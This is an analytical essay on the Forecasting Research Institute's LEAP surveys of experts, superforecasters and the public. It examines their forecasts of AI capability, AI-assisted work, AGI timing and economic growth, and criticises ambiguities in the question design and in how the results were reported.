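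The rationales also showed that participants interpreted the question differently. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts tended to count only help that mathematicians couldn't have done without. From the forecasts alone, this would have looked like a disagreement about AI. FRI dropped the results of another question, about the use of AI in schools, because so many participants misread it.

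The published summaries are less precise than the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues mostly write that "many" experts made an argument or that it was "a common sentiment", without counting them, so readers can't tell whether 20% or 60% of the experts found an argument convincing.

### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

In Wave 1, FRI described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. They cover what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. A capability counts only if the AI system is at least roughly as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same time.

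In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can:

- review the scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student, though it rarely solves hard problems in a new way;
- do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours;
- match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and plan and book a family holiday;
- write a decent short story, but not a novel without heavy human editing, and make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label;
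- make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.

No car can drive itself everywhere in this scenario, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.

In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario falls between the slow and rapid ones.

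FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

In November 2025, a reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that these were forecasts of vote shares and couldn't be read as probabilities, and another reader pressed the point with FRI. They were right, because a candidate who expects 23% of the vote doesn't have a 23% chance of winning.

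To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let *p* be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of votes she expects for "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects if it isn't. The share she should expect overall is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Three people with very different views can all arrive at 23%:

| | Chance that progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it is | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
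|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2% | 72% | 22% | 23% |
| Priya | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Maria | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Tom is almost sure that progress won't be rapid, but he expects many panelists to call it rapid anyway. Maria thinks it could well be rapid, but she expects that half the panel wouldn't say so if it were. Only Priya's 23% is also her probability that progress will be rapid, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

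Even someone who understands the question may not know which number to give, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Priya expects the vote for "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%, with a 23% chance of 100%. If FRI scores her by squared error, her best answer is the average, 23%. If it used the plain distance between forecast and result, her best answer would be 0%, the more likely outcome.

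Many participants probably didn't think about any of this. The scenario descriptions take up several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had just given his own probabilities. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions, in unknown proportions. Members of the public gave rapid progress an average of 26%, higher than the experts did, although they expected slower progress on most other questions. That comparison is hard to interpret.

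FRI accepted the criticism, and by early December it had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the design, saying that the vote, as with other panel-judged questions, gives FRI a result to score forecasts against. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. If a stubborn expert would call progress rapid whatever happened, his forecast of his colleagues' votes might be more useful than his own opinion. The question was one of 18 and had little effect on the paper's main findings.

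These are fair points, and the last is important, since most LEAP questions resolve by outside measurement and don't have this problem. But the correction only changed the description of the result. FRI still doesn't have the probabilities many readers wanted, because it never asked for them. It would have been better to ask for each person's own probability first, without scoring it, and then for a forecast of the vote.

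The panel may no longer exist when the vote is due at the end of 2030, because LEAP's planned minimum of three years ends in the middle of 2028.

The first reader also objected that the slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest option. Someone who thought AI would stall in 2025 still had to forecast votes for one of the three. FRI replied that "best match" covers this case, since anything slower than the slow scenario is still closest to it, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. An answer of "slow" is therefore hard to interpret, because it covers everything from no progress to household robots that load dishwashers. Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario in one place as a plateau close to current abilities, which understates the progress it includes.

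### What repeated surveys add

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds as well as whether the median forecast changed. Separate surveys of different people can show only the change in the median. Wave 8, in spring 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FRI can also check whether people who forecast accurately on questions that resolve within a year or two differ from the others in their views about 2040. FRI found no such pattern in the XPT, but LEAP's uniform questions should give a clearer result.

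The panel's median forecast can change when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 experts give an event a 20% chance and another 50 give it 40%, so the median is 30%. If ten of the low forecasters leave, the median jumps to 40%, while the mean rises only to 31%. FRI can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both times, though this makes the sample smaller. Raking would help only if the people who left differed from those who stayed in something FRI had measured, such as age or employer.

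Comparisons also require the question to stay the same. If FRI asks about work hours again and shows the newer baseline of 4.1%, forecasts may rise just because the baseline did. The scenario question is harder to repeat, because fixing its confusing wording would make the new answers no longer comparable with those from 2025.

Taking part may also change how the panelists forecast. FRI publishes each wave's results and plans to tell participants how accurate they have been. This may well make them better forecasters, but it also lets them see what the other experts think. If their forecasts converge over three years, some of the convergence may come from reading each other's answers, and experts outside the panel may not have moved in the same way.

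Most people will learn about the panel's results from short summaries, which can easily leave out the wording of the question when they report what "the average expert" thinks, as happened with the 23%. Good Judgment, which supplied the panel's superforecasters, later criticised FRI's summary of Wave 5. The full distributions and exact questions are safer to rely on than the headlines.

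## What the panel expects of AI capability and AI research

The typical expert on LEAP expects AI systems to get much better over the next few years and become widely used at work, but doesn't seem to expect a sudden break with the past. It is harder to tell what the panel thinks about AI speeding up its own development, because most of the relevant forecasts address it only indirectly, through subjects such as hiring at technology companies, the length of software tasks AI can do, and the arrival of AGI.

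### Expectations for 2030, as of 2025

In the first three waves, which FRI ran in the summer and autumn of 2025, experts expected, on average, 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. The median was 20%, and Murphy and colleagues report that the middle half of experts answered between 10% and 30%. These are forecasts of a vote, so they are only a rough guide to how likely experts thought rapid progress was. Still, few of them can have thought it very likely, and one called the scenario "unhinged." Anyone who expected AI to find cures for cancer by itself would presumably also expect more than a fifth of the panel to choose that scenario.

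The experts expected AI use at work to grow steadily. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that copies one of LEAP's questions, gives their median forecasts as 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. That is growth of 41% a year until 2027 and 31% a year afterwards, a slight slowdown in proportional terms. The public's median for 2030 was only 10%. The experts' 2025 forecast was no higher than the revised baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, which suggests that they relied heavily on the older figure of 2% that FRI had shown them.

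This question measures how much people use AI, not how much AI can do. Two other forecasts have a similar limitation. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and drugs discovered with recent AI methods to bring in 25% of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040. When FRI pooled the experts' full distributions, the median for drugs was 6% in 2030. Much of that delay has little to do with AI's abilities, because drugs usually spend years in trials before they reach the market. Someone who expects AI to be superb at finding drugs by 2028 could still give a low number for 2030.

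Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts in these waves, and the differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. When they disagreed, superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

### Indirect signs of automated AI research

Wave 4, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about whether AI could cause an explosion in its own capabilities by automating AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose several measurable quantities that might change if this were happening. The table gives the median forecasts, with a dash where FRI's summary has no figure for a group.

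| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 (7% at the time) | 7.8% | 10% | – |
| Value per employee at top AI companies, end of 2030 ($14.2 million at the time) | $20 million | – | – |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
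| Capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, end of 2030 (36 GW in 2024) | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |

A halt in **entry-level hiring** might be the first sign that AI is beginning to do the work of a research team, because junior engineers tend to get small, well-defined tasks, which AI can take over first. Beginners' share of new hires was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but had since dropped to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040.

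Some forecasters mentioned AI as a reason. One thought companies would combine contractors with AI tools and keep mostly mid-level staff. Others pointed to the wider economy, which could produce the same low number without any automation.

The share of hires who are beginners also doesn't show changes in total hiring. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people one year, 70 of them beginners. The next year AI is doing most of its engineering, so it hires only 100 people, seven of them beginners. Hiring has fallen by 90%, but the share is still 7%. If AI replaced experienced engineers faster than beginners, the share would rise. So a forecast that the share will stay flat is compatible with either very little automation or a great deal.

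**Value per employee** should rise if AI lets a small staff do the work of a large one. A company that halved its staff and kept its value would double the figure. The median expert expected it to rise only about 41% by the end of 2030, or 6.7% a year, and then more slowly to $32 million in 2040. The median expert therefore doesn't seem to expect companies to replace most of their researchers.

But the measure is very noisy, because it depends on what investors think a company is worth. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the figure would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The upper value is above the median forecast for 2030, so an ordinary good year for AI shares could produce a bigger change than five years of expected growth. AI companies might also use the money they save on research staff to hire other people, such as salespeople.

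**Tiny companies worth $10 billion** would be a much more extreme sign. With five employees, such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per person, a hundred times what the median expert expected of top AI companies in 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", but those would be worth only $100 million per person.

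All three groups gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027, and their median dates fell between 2031 and 2033. This is the boldest of the four forecasts. It implies that experts thought a handful of companies could soon run with almost no people, even though they expected little change at the average AI company. Even if this happened, we wouldn't learn much about AI research from it, because the question counts only full-time employees, so a company could qualify with hundreds of contractors, and investors might value a new company at $10 billion for what they hope it will do later.

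**Data-centre capacity** measures the supply of computing power, which could limit automated research even if AI did all the intellectual work. FRI used the International Energy Agency's definition of a hyperscale data centre as one with a capacity of 100 megawatts. The experts' median forecast of 92 GW for 2030 implies growth of about 17% a year from 2024. That forecast is close to the middle of the agency's own projection of 62 to 108 GW, so it adds little new information.

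The panel's median forecast is that data-centre capacity will be 2.6 times as large in 2030 as in 2024. The computing power used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued over the same six years, the largest training run would use 5⁶, or about 15,600, times as much computing power. Larger data-centre capacity would supply only a factor of 2.6, so the remaining factor of about 6,000 would have to come from more efficient chips, longer runs and developers putting far more of the world's capacity into a single run. Those seem unlikely to be enough. The panel's median therefore suggests that growth in training compute will slow well before 2030, in which case any acceleration would have to come from better algorithms.

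Answers to an earlier LEAP question also suggest that experts expect slower growth in the 2030s. The median expert expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise about sevenfold in the roughly five years between the survey and 2030, to 7%, and then to less than double by 2040, to 12%.

None of these four indicators measures the speed of AI research. A company could automate most of its research and keep the resulting systems to itself for months, with little effect on its hiring or on the number of data centres. A stock-market bubble could also change all four a lot. Some panelists thought high valuations and the rush to build were signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in much more revenue without more staff, so two people could give the same number for opposite reasons.

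Forecasts of how much of the work at AI companies AI does without help, or of how fast algorithms are improving, would be more direct, but FRI's published summary of Wave 4 has neither. Its closest measure was a benchmark of hard programming problems, and a new model reached the experts' median for 2030 soon after the survey closed. The pilot with METR had only eighteen participants, but its questions were about the pace of AI progress itself, so it is better evidence on this point than a much larger survey about hiring and valuations.

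### Software tasks that take a working day

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question much closer to research work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon measure, which then stood at 1.5 hours for an 80% success rate on software tasks. Participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year in which a model would reach eight hours.

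| | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. But both groups' answers have an odd feature in common. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings,

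log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.18,

and the experts expected this to happen in a little over eight months, so they expected a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only slightly more, 1.23 doublings. At the same pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts' median was 2030, three to four years after the end of 2026 instead of nine months. On these numbers the doubling time would jump from seven months to somewhere between 29 and 39 months.

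The superforecasters' medians also imply a slowdown, though a milder one, with the doubling time rising from about seven months to between 10 and 20 months.

Some participants may have expected progress to stall after 2026. Others may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, or may not have compared their two answers. People are often bad at projecting steady doubling and tend to draw something closer to a straight line. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December would reach eight hours in mid-2028, which is much closer to the superforecasters' answer. The medians can also come from different people, so perhaps nobody held this exact pair of views. I think failure to compare the answers is probably part of the explanation, because a forecaster with a reason to expect the doubling time to quadruple would likely have thought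 that progress might be slower in 2026 too.

The panel's two growth rates imply very different dates for automated research. In the pilot with METR, participants considered AI that could beat human researchers at projects lasting a month, or about 167 working hours, which is 4.4 doublings beyond eight hours. Those doublings would take about two and a half years at a rate of one every seven months, but between eleven and fourteen years at the experts' slower pace. Both estimates may be too short, since a month of open-ended research is probably harder than a software task of the same length. A forecaster who agrees with the panel about 2026 could therefore expect AI to handle month-long tasks around 2030 or in the 2040s, depending on which growth rate she trusts.

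The 2026 forecasts already look low. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Whether AI will beat superforecasters

Superforecasters had also given earlier dates than experts in Wave 5, which FRI published in February 2026. The question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

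Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that many superforecasters expected AI to win partly because of how the benchmark works. The statistical adjustment for the age of the human score is uncertain, and many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Their forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that they had become enthusiastic about AI.

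AI systems also get many attempts, since FRI tests several of them every two weeks. Suppose one system is slightly worse than the superforecasters and has a 2% chance of beating their score by luck in any given round. Over the 26 rounds in a year, its chance of doing so at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 41%,

if the rounds are independent. With several such systems it would be higher still.

The objections come from the panel's own explanations and seem right to me, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in playing down their defeat. Not all of the objections point towards an early date. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard". An early median date is evidence that superforecasters expect AI to do well on a particular test, but only weak evidence of how well they think it will do at research.

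### When AGI might arrive

In Wave 8, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, assuming that it did. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
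- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in FRI's summary describes it differently, as AI beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be harder to meet on one point and perhaps easier on another.)

The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. The median expert gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later.

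People will naturally read this as "experts think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", but the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. For a forecaster who gave all of the experts' medians, the overall chances are lower:

| AGI by | Assuming it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, this would happen around 2057 or 2058 if her conditional chance rises in a straight line between the two dates. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047.

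These forecasts are much later than those of AI company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years. Murphy and colleagues concluded from the first three waves that the median expert expected much slower progress than these leaders did. They had to rely partly on the vote-share question, and the AGI dates are better evidence. The definitions still differ, but the median expert thought there was at most a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, four years after the end of Hassabis's range.

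The AGI answers are another reason not to treat the disputed 23% from Wave 1 as a probability. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of Wave 9, describes the rapid scenario as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. That is more than AGI requires, since FRI's definition leaves out physical work. If experts had thought the rapid scenario had a 23% chance by 2030, they should have given AGI at least as high a chance by 2039, but they gave about 20%. The comparison is inexact because the numbers come from different surveys, one is an average and the other combines two medians, and a panelist could choose "rapid" as the closest match without every detail having come true.

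### What the AGI date does and doesn't tell us about acceleration

AGI, as FRI defines it, could arrive long after AI has transformed AI research, because the definition covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation. If AI became better than any human at programming, mathematics and designing experiments in 2032, but was still worse than a very good therapist or trial lawyer in 2045, it wouldn't yet be AGI, even though AI research might have been running without people for 13 years. A system that a company uses only internally wouldn't count either, because AGI has to be commercially available.

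The panel's verdict probably adds a delay as well, because a majority must agree that AGI exists and some panelists may take years to accept it.

On the other hand, someone who believes in an intelligence explosion wouldn't expect a long gap between automated AI research and AGI, because rapidly self-improving AI would soon learn to do other work, such as therapy and law. The median expert's dates are 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Eight-hour tasks are well short of automated research, so these dates are consistent with an explosion in the 2040s. But they suggest that experts don't expect competent AI programmers to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else.

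In explanations written in 2025, one expert on the panel argued that bottlenecks become more important as everything around them speeds up. If world shipping grew enormously, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does today, and the economy may have thousands of such bottlenecks that nobody will notice until AI speeds up the work on either side of them. Another expert thought that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. Panelists who expected faster progress were more impressed by the recent past. One called the previous three years' progress immense and thought another five could produce highly autonomous systems. A more skeptical panelist, considering nearly the same period since ChatGPT's release, saw nothing to justify a forecast of rapid progress.

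In Wave 8, FRI asked more systematically what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and also asked for a date for the rapid scenario, but it left both sets of results out of its summary. Since then, FRI has used the scenarios mainly to ask about consequences. In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, it asked for forecasts about health and income conditional on the scenarios. FRI summarised that wave in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

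### Changing views of AI's impact by 2040

FRI has repeated one question from Wave 1, which asks how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The writer Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their broad effect on society:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
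| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

There are lower levels too, including "technology of the year", with the VCR as an example. Participants spread 100% across the levels, and FRI calculates each person's expected level by weighting the levels by their probabilities. If Maria gives 30% to Level 7, 40% to Level 8, 20% to Level 9 and 10% to Level 10, her expected level is

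0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.1.

In Wave 8, the experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities: 34%, 23% and 8.5%. So both groups saw roughly a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, and about the same chance that it would matter less than electricity.

264 experts and superforecasters had answered in both waves, about nine months apart. These are the averages for people who took part both times:

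| | Wave 1 (2025) | Wave 8 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "decade" to "century". The superforecasters' rise is equivalent to moving 39 points, a large change in nine months. The gap between the two groups fell by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

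Most of the experts' shift was probably towards Level 8 from the levels below it. The probability that all experts together gave to Level 9 or above rose only slightly, from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "decade" to "century". On this evidence, the main change was that fewer people thought AI might turn out to be a modest technology, not that more people expected it to remake civilisation.

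FRI reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. If those shares describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people raised their forecasts by that much and 29 lowered them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five, so the large changes alone are weak evidence of a trend. The averages are more informative because they include everyone's smaller changes.

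The averages treat every step of the scale as equal, so going from credit cards to electricity counts the same as going from agriculture to the rise of humans. A person who moved a little probability to Level 10 might have changed her view of the future far more than the change in her expected level suggests.

The superforecasters may have raised their forecasts because they were impressed by new AI systems released between the two surveys. They may also have been influenced by the experts. FRI published the first results in November 2025, so by Wave 8 the superforecasters could see that experts had rated AI's likely impact higher than they had. A good forecaster gives some weight to what informed people think, so they might have moved towards the experts' answer without learning anything new about AI. The experts had less reason to raise their forecasts in this way, since the superforecasters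 and the public had both given lower answers, but their forecasts rose anyway.

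## Economists' and forecasters' expectations of growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), FRI's main study of AI and growth, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy both under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and with no assumption about AI. The typical respondent expected AI to be much better by 2030, but the economy to grow at about the same rate as today.

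Answering took eight hours on average, and of the 4,866 experts FRI invited, only 147 finished. Of these, 121 met its criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those FRI had invited. Only two of the 69 economists came from its list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. FRI weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for this, so some economists' answers count up to 13 times as much as others'.

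### Growth forecasts by group

In LEAP's first wave, FRI had asked what share of panelists would vote for each scenario. This time it asked for the probability that each scenario would win the most votes from a panel of experts at the end of 2030. These were the average answers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
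| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists' 14% for rapid progress can't be compared directly with the 23% from LEAP's first wave, because the 23% was an expected share of the vote. FRI showed participants LEAP's earlier forecasts next to the question, which may have shifted everyone's answers in the same direction.

The next table gives median forecasts of annual inflation-adjusted (real) GDP growth. "2030" and "2050" each mean the average over the five years to the start of that year.

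| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, no assumption | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2030, slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2030, moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 2030, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2050, no assumption | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2050, slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2050, moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
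| 2050, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is 3.5%. The abstract of Karger and colleagues' study gives "around 4%", which can mislead readers about economists' views because it is the median for economists and AI experts together. Weighting lowered the economists' median from 4.0%, so the more senior and North American economists, whose forecasts it counted more heavily, apparently expected less growth.

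The 2030 forecasts are a poor guide to growth in an economy with rapid AI. The scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends at the start of that year, so most of the five years would pass before AI reached the level described. Part of the period was also over when people answered. If growth was 2.4% in each of the first two years, it would have to average about 3.9% over the remaining three to bring the five-year average up to 3.3%. The 2050 forecasts are a better guide to what people think very capable AI would do to growth.

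Without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, the economists forecast growth of 2.5%, which is close to the recent rate of 2.4% but higher than most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029, eight of which fall between 1.9% and 2.1%. The exception is the White House budget office's, at 2.8%. The two comparable forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%, so the economists expect growth in 2050 to be about a percentage point higher than official forecasters do. AI probably doesn't explain all of that difference, since the economists expect 2.0% even if AI progress is slow.

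Superforecasters considered rapid progress slightly less likely than economists did but expected slightly more growth if it happened. I would give this little weight because the 95% confidence intervals for the two medians in 2050 overlap, at 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 2.8% to 5.0% for superforecasters.

### Productivity and work

Participants also forecast labour productivity (output per hour worked), total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) and labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one). In each cell below, the first number is the forecast with no assumption about progress, and the second is the forecast assuming rapid progress.

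| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, 2030 | 2.0% / 3.2% | 2.2% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.6% | 2.0% / 3.0% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2050 | 2.5% / 4.0% | 3.1% / 5.0% | 2.1% / 3.5% | 2.2% / 4.0% |
| Total factor productivity growth, 2030 | 1.2% / 2.0% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Total factor productivity growth, 2050 | 1.5% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 1.3% / 2.5% |
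| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.3% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 58.0% |

Output grows at roughly the rate of output per hour plus the rate at which total hours grow. For 2050, the economists' median for both GDP and labour productivity is 2.5% with no assumption, which implies that hours stay flat. Under rapid progress, productivity grows at 4.0% and GDP at 3.5%, so hours must fall by about half a percent a year. Rapid AI adds 1.5 points to the growth of output per hour, but people work less, and only one point reaches GDP. (This is approximate, because the productivity figure leaves out farms and most of government.)

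Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would lead to about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. The economists forecast labour force participation of 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. Applied to about 270 million people, the 4.2-point difference comes to 11 million, which Karger and colleagues round down. "Lost jobs" is a loose description, since some of those people might choose to stop working in a richer country. The economists were also very unsure. Their pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of people would be in the labour force by 2050 if progress is rapid.

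### What an extra point of growth adds up to

At 2.5% a year the economy doubles in 28 years, and at 3.5% in 20. Over 25 years, an extra point a year makes the economy larger by a factor of

(1.035 / 1.025)²⁵ ≈ 1.27.

Karger and colleagues get a slightly smaller effect, because the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress starts at 3.3% and reaches 3.5% only in the 2040s. Assuming a straight line between the two periods, they project annual output of $54.7 trillion in 2050, which is $11 trillion, or 25%, more than the $43.7 trillion projected with no assumption about AI. When I do the same calculation with the AI experts' medians under rapid progress, I get about $71 trillion.

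Most households would gain much less. The economists' median forecast for the middle household's income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, is $100,000 under rapid progress and $93,175 with no assumption about AI progress. So an economy that is 25% larger would leave the middle household only 7% better off. Economists expected workers' share of output to be 45% instead of 50%, with more going to owners of capital.

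### Whether the forecasts fit together

A forecaster's overall expectation should equal her expectations for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With the economists' average probabilities and median growth rates for 2030, this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

exactly the median they gave when asked directly. For 2050 the weighted figure is 2.6%, and the direct answer was again 2.5%. The AI experts' numbers fit less well. For 2050 their weighted figure is 3.7% and their direct answer was 3.0%.

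This doesn't show that the AI experts contradicted themselves, because the rule is about averages and these are medians. Suppose Maria thinks there is an 86% chance of 2% growth and a 14% chance of 10% growth. Her average is

0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 10 ≈ 3.1%,

but her median is 2%, since that is what she expects to happen more than half the time. Group medians can also come from different people, as in the pilot with METR. The AI experts' forecasts are especially lopsided. For 2050 under rapid progress, the top quarter of them gave central forecasts of 10% or more, while the top quarter of economists started at 4.5%.

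The survey's design also partly explains the economists' near-perfect match. FRI checked whether respondents' conditional and overall forecasts were compatible, and let respondents revise them if they weren't.

The calculation is still useful for showing how little the economists' growth forecasts depend on AI progress. If an economist with these views moved ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, her forecast for 2030 would rise by only

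0.10 × (3.3 − 2.0) = 0.13 points.

Something close to this happened in February 2026, when LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. (They were different economists, so this isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.)

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

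Data from Karger and colleagues suggest that people who expect very different growth disagree more about how capable AI would affect the economy than about how capable AI will become. Cunningham (2025), whom they quote, argues instead that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

They pool the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030 and split the variance into four parts, using an extended version of LEAP's split between uncertainty and disagreement:

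| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows make up the 5% of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. Nearly all of that 5% comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen. Disagreement between economists about AI accounts for 0.3% of the total variation, about a fiftieth as much as disagreement about its effects. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes a Twitter summary of the study that mistakenly attributes 5.2% of the variance to "disagreement about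 AI capabilities themselves".

A short calculation shows where the 5% comes from. If a scenario has probability *p* and average growth in it is *d* points higher than otherwise, the variance between scenarios is

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

The economists give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect it to add about one percentage point to growth compared with the other two scenarios. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.23.

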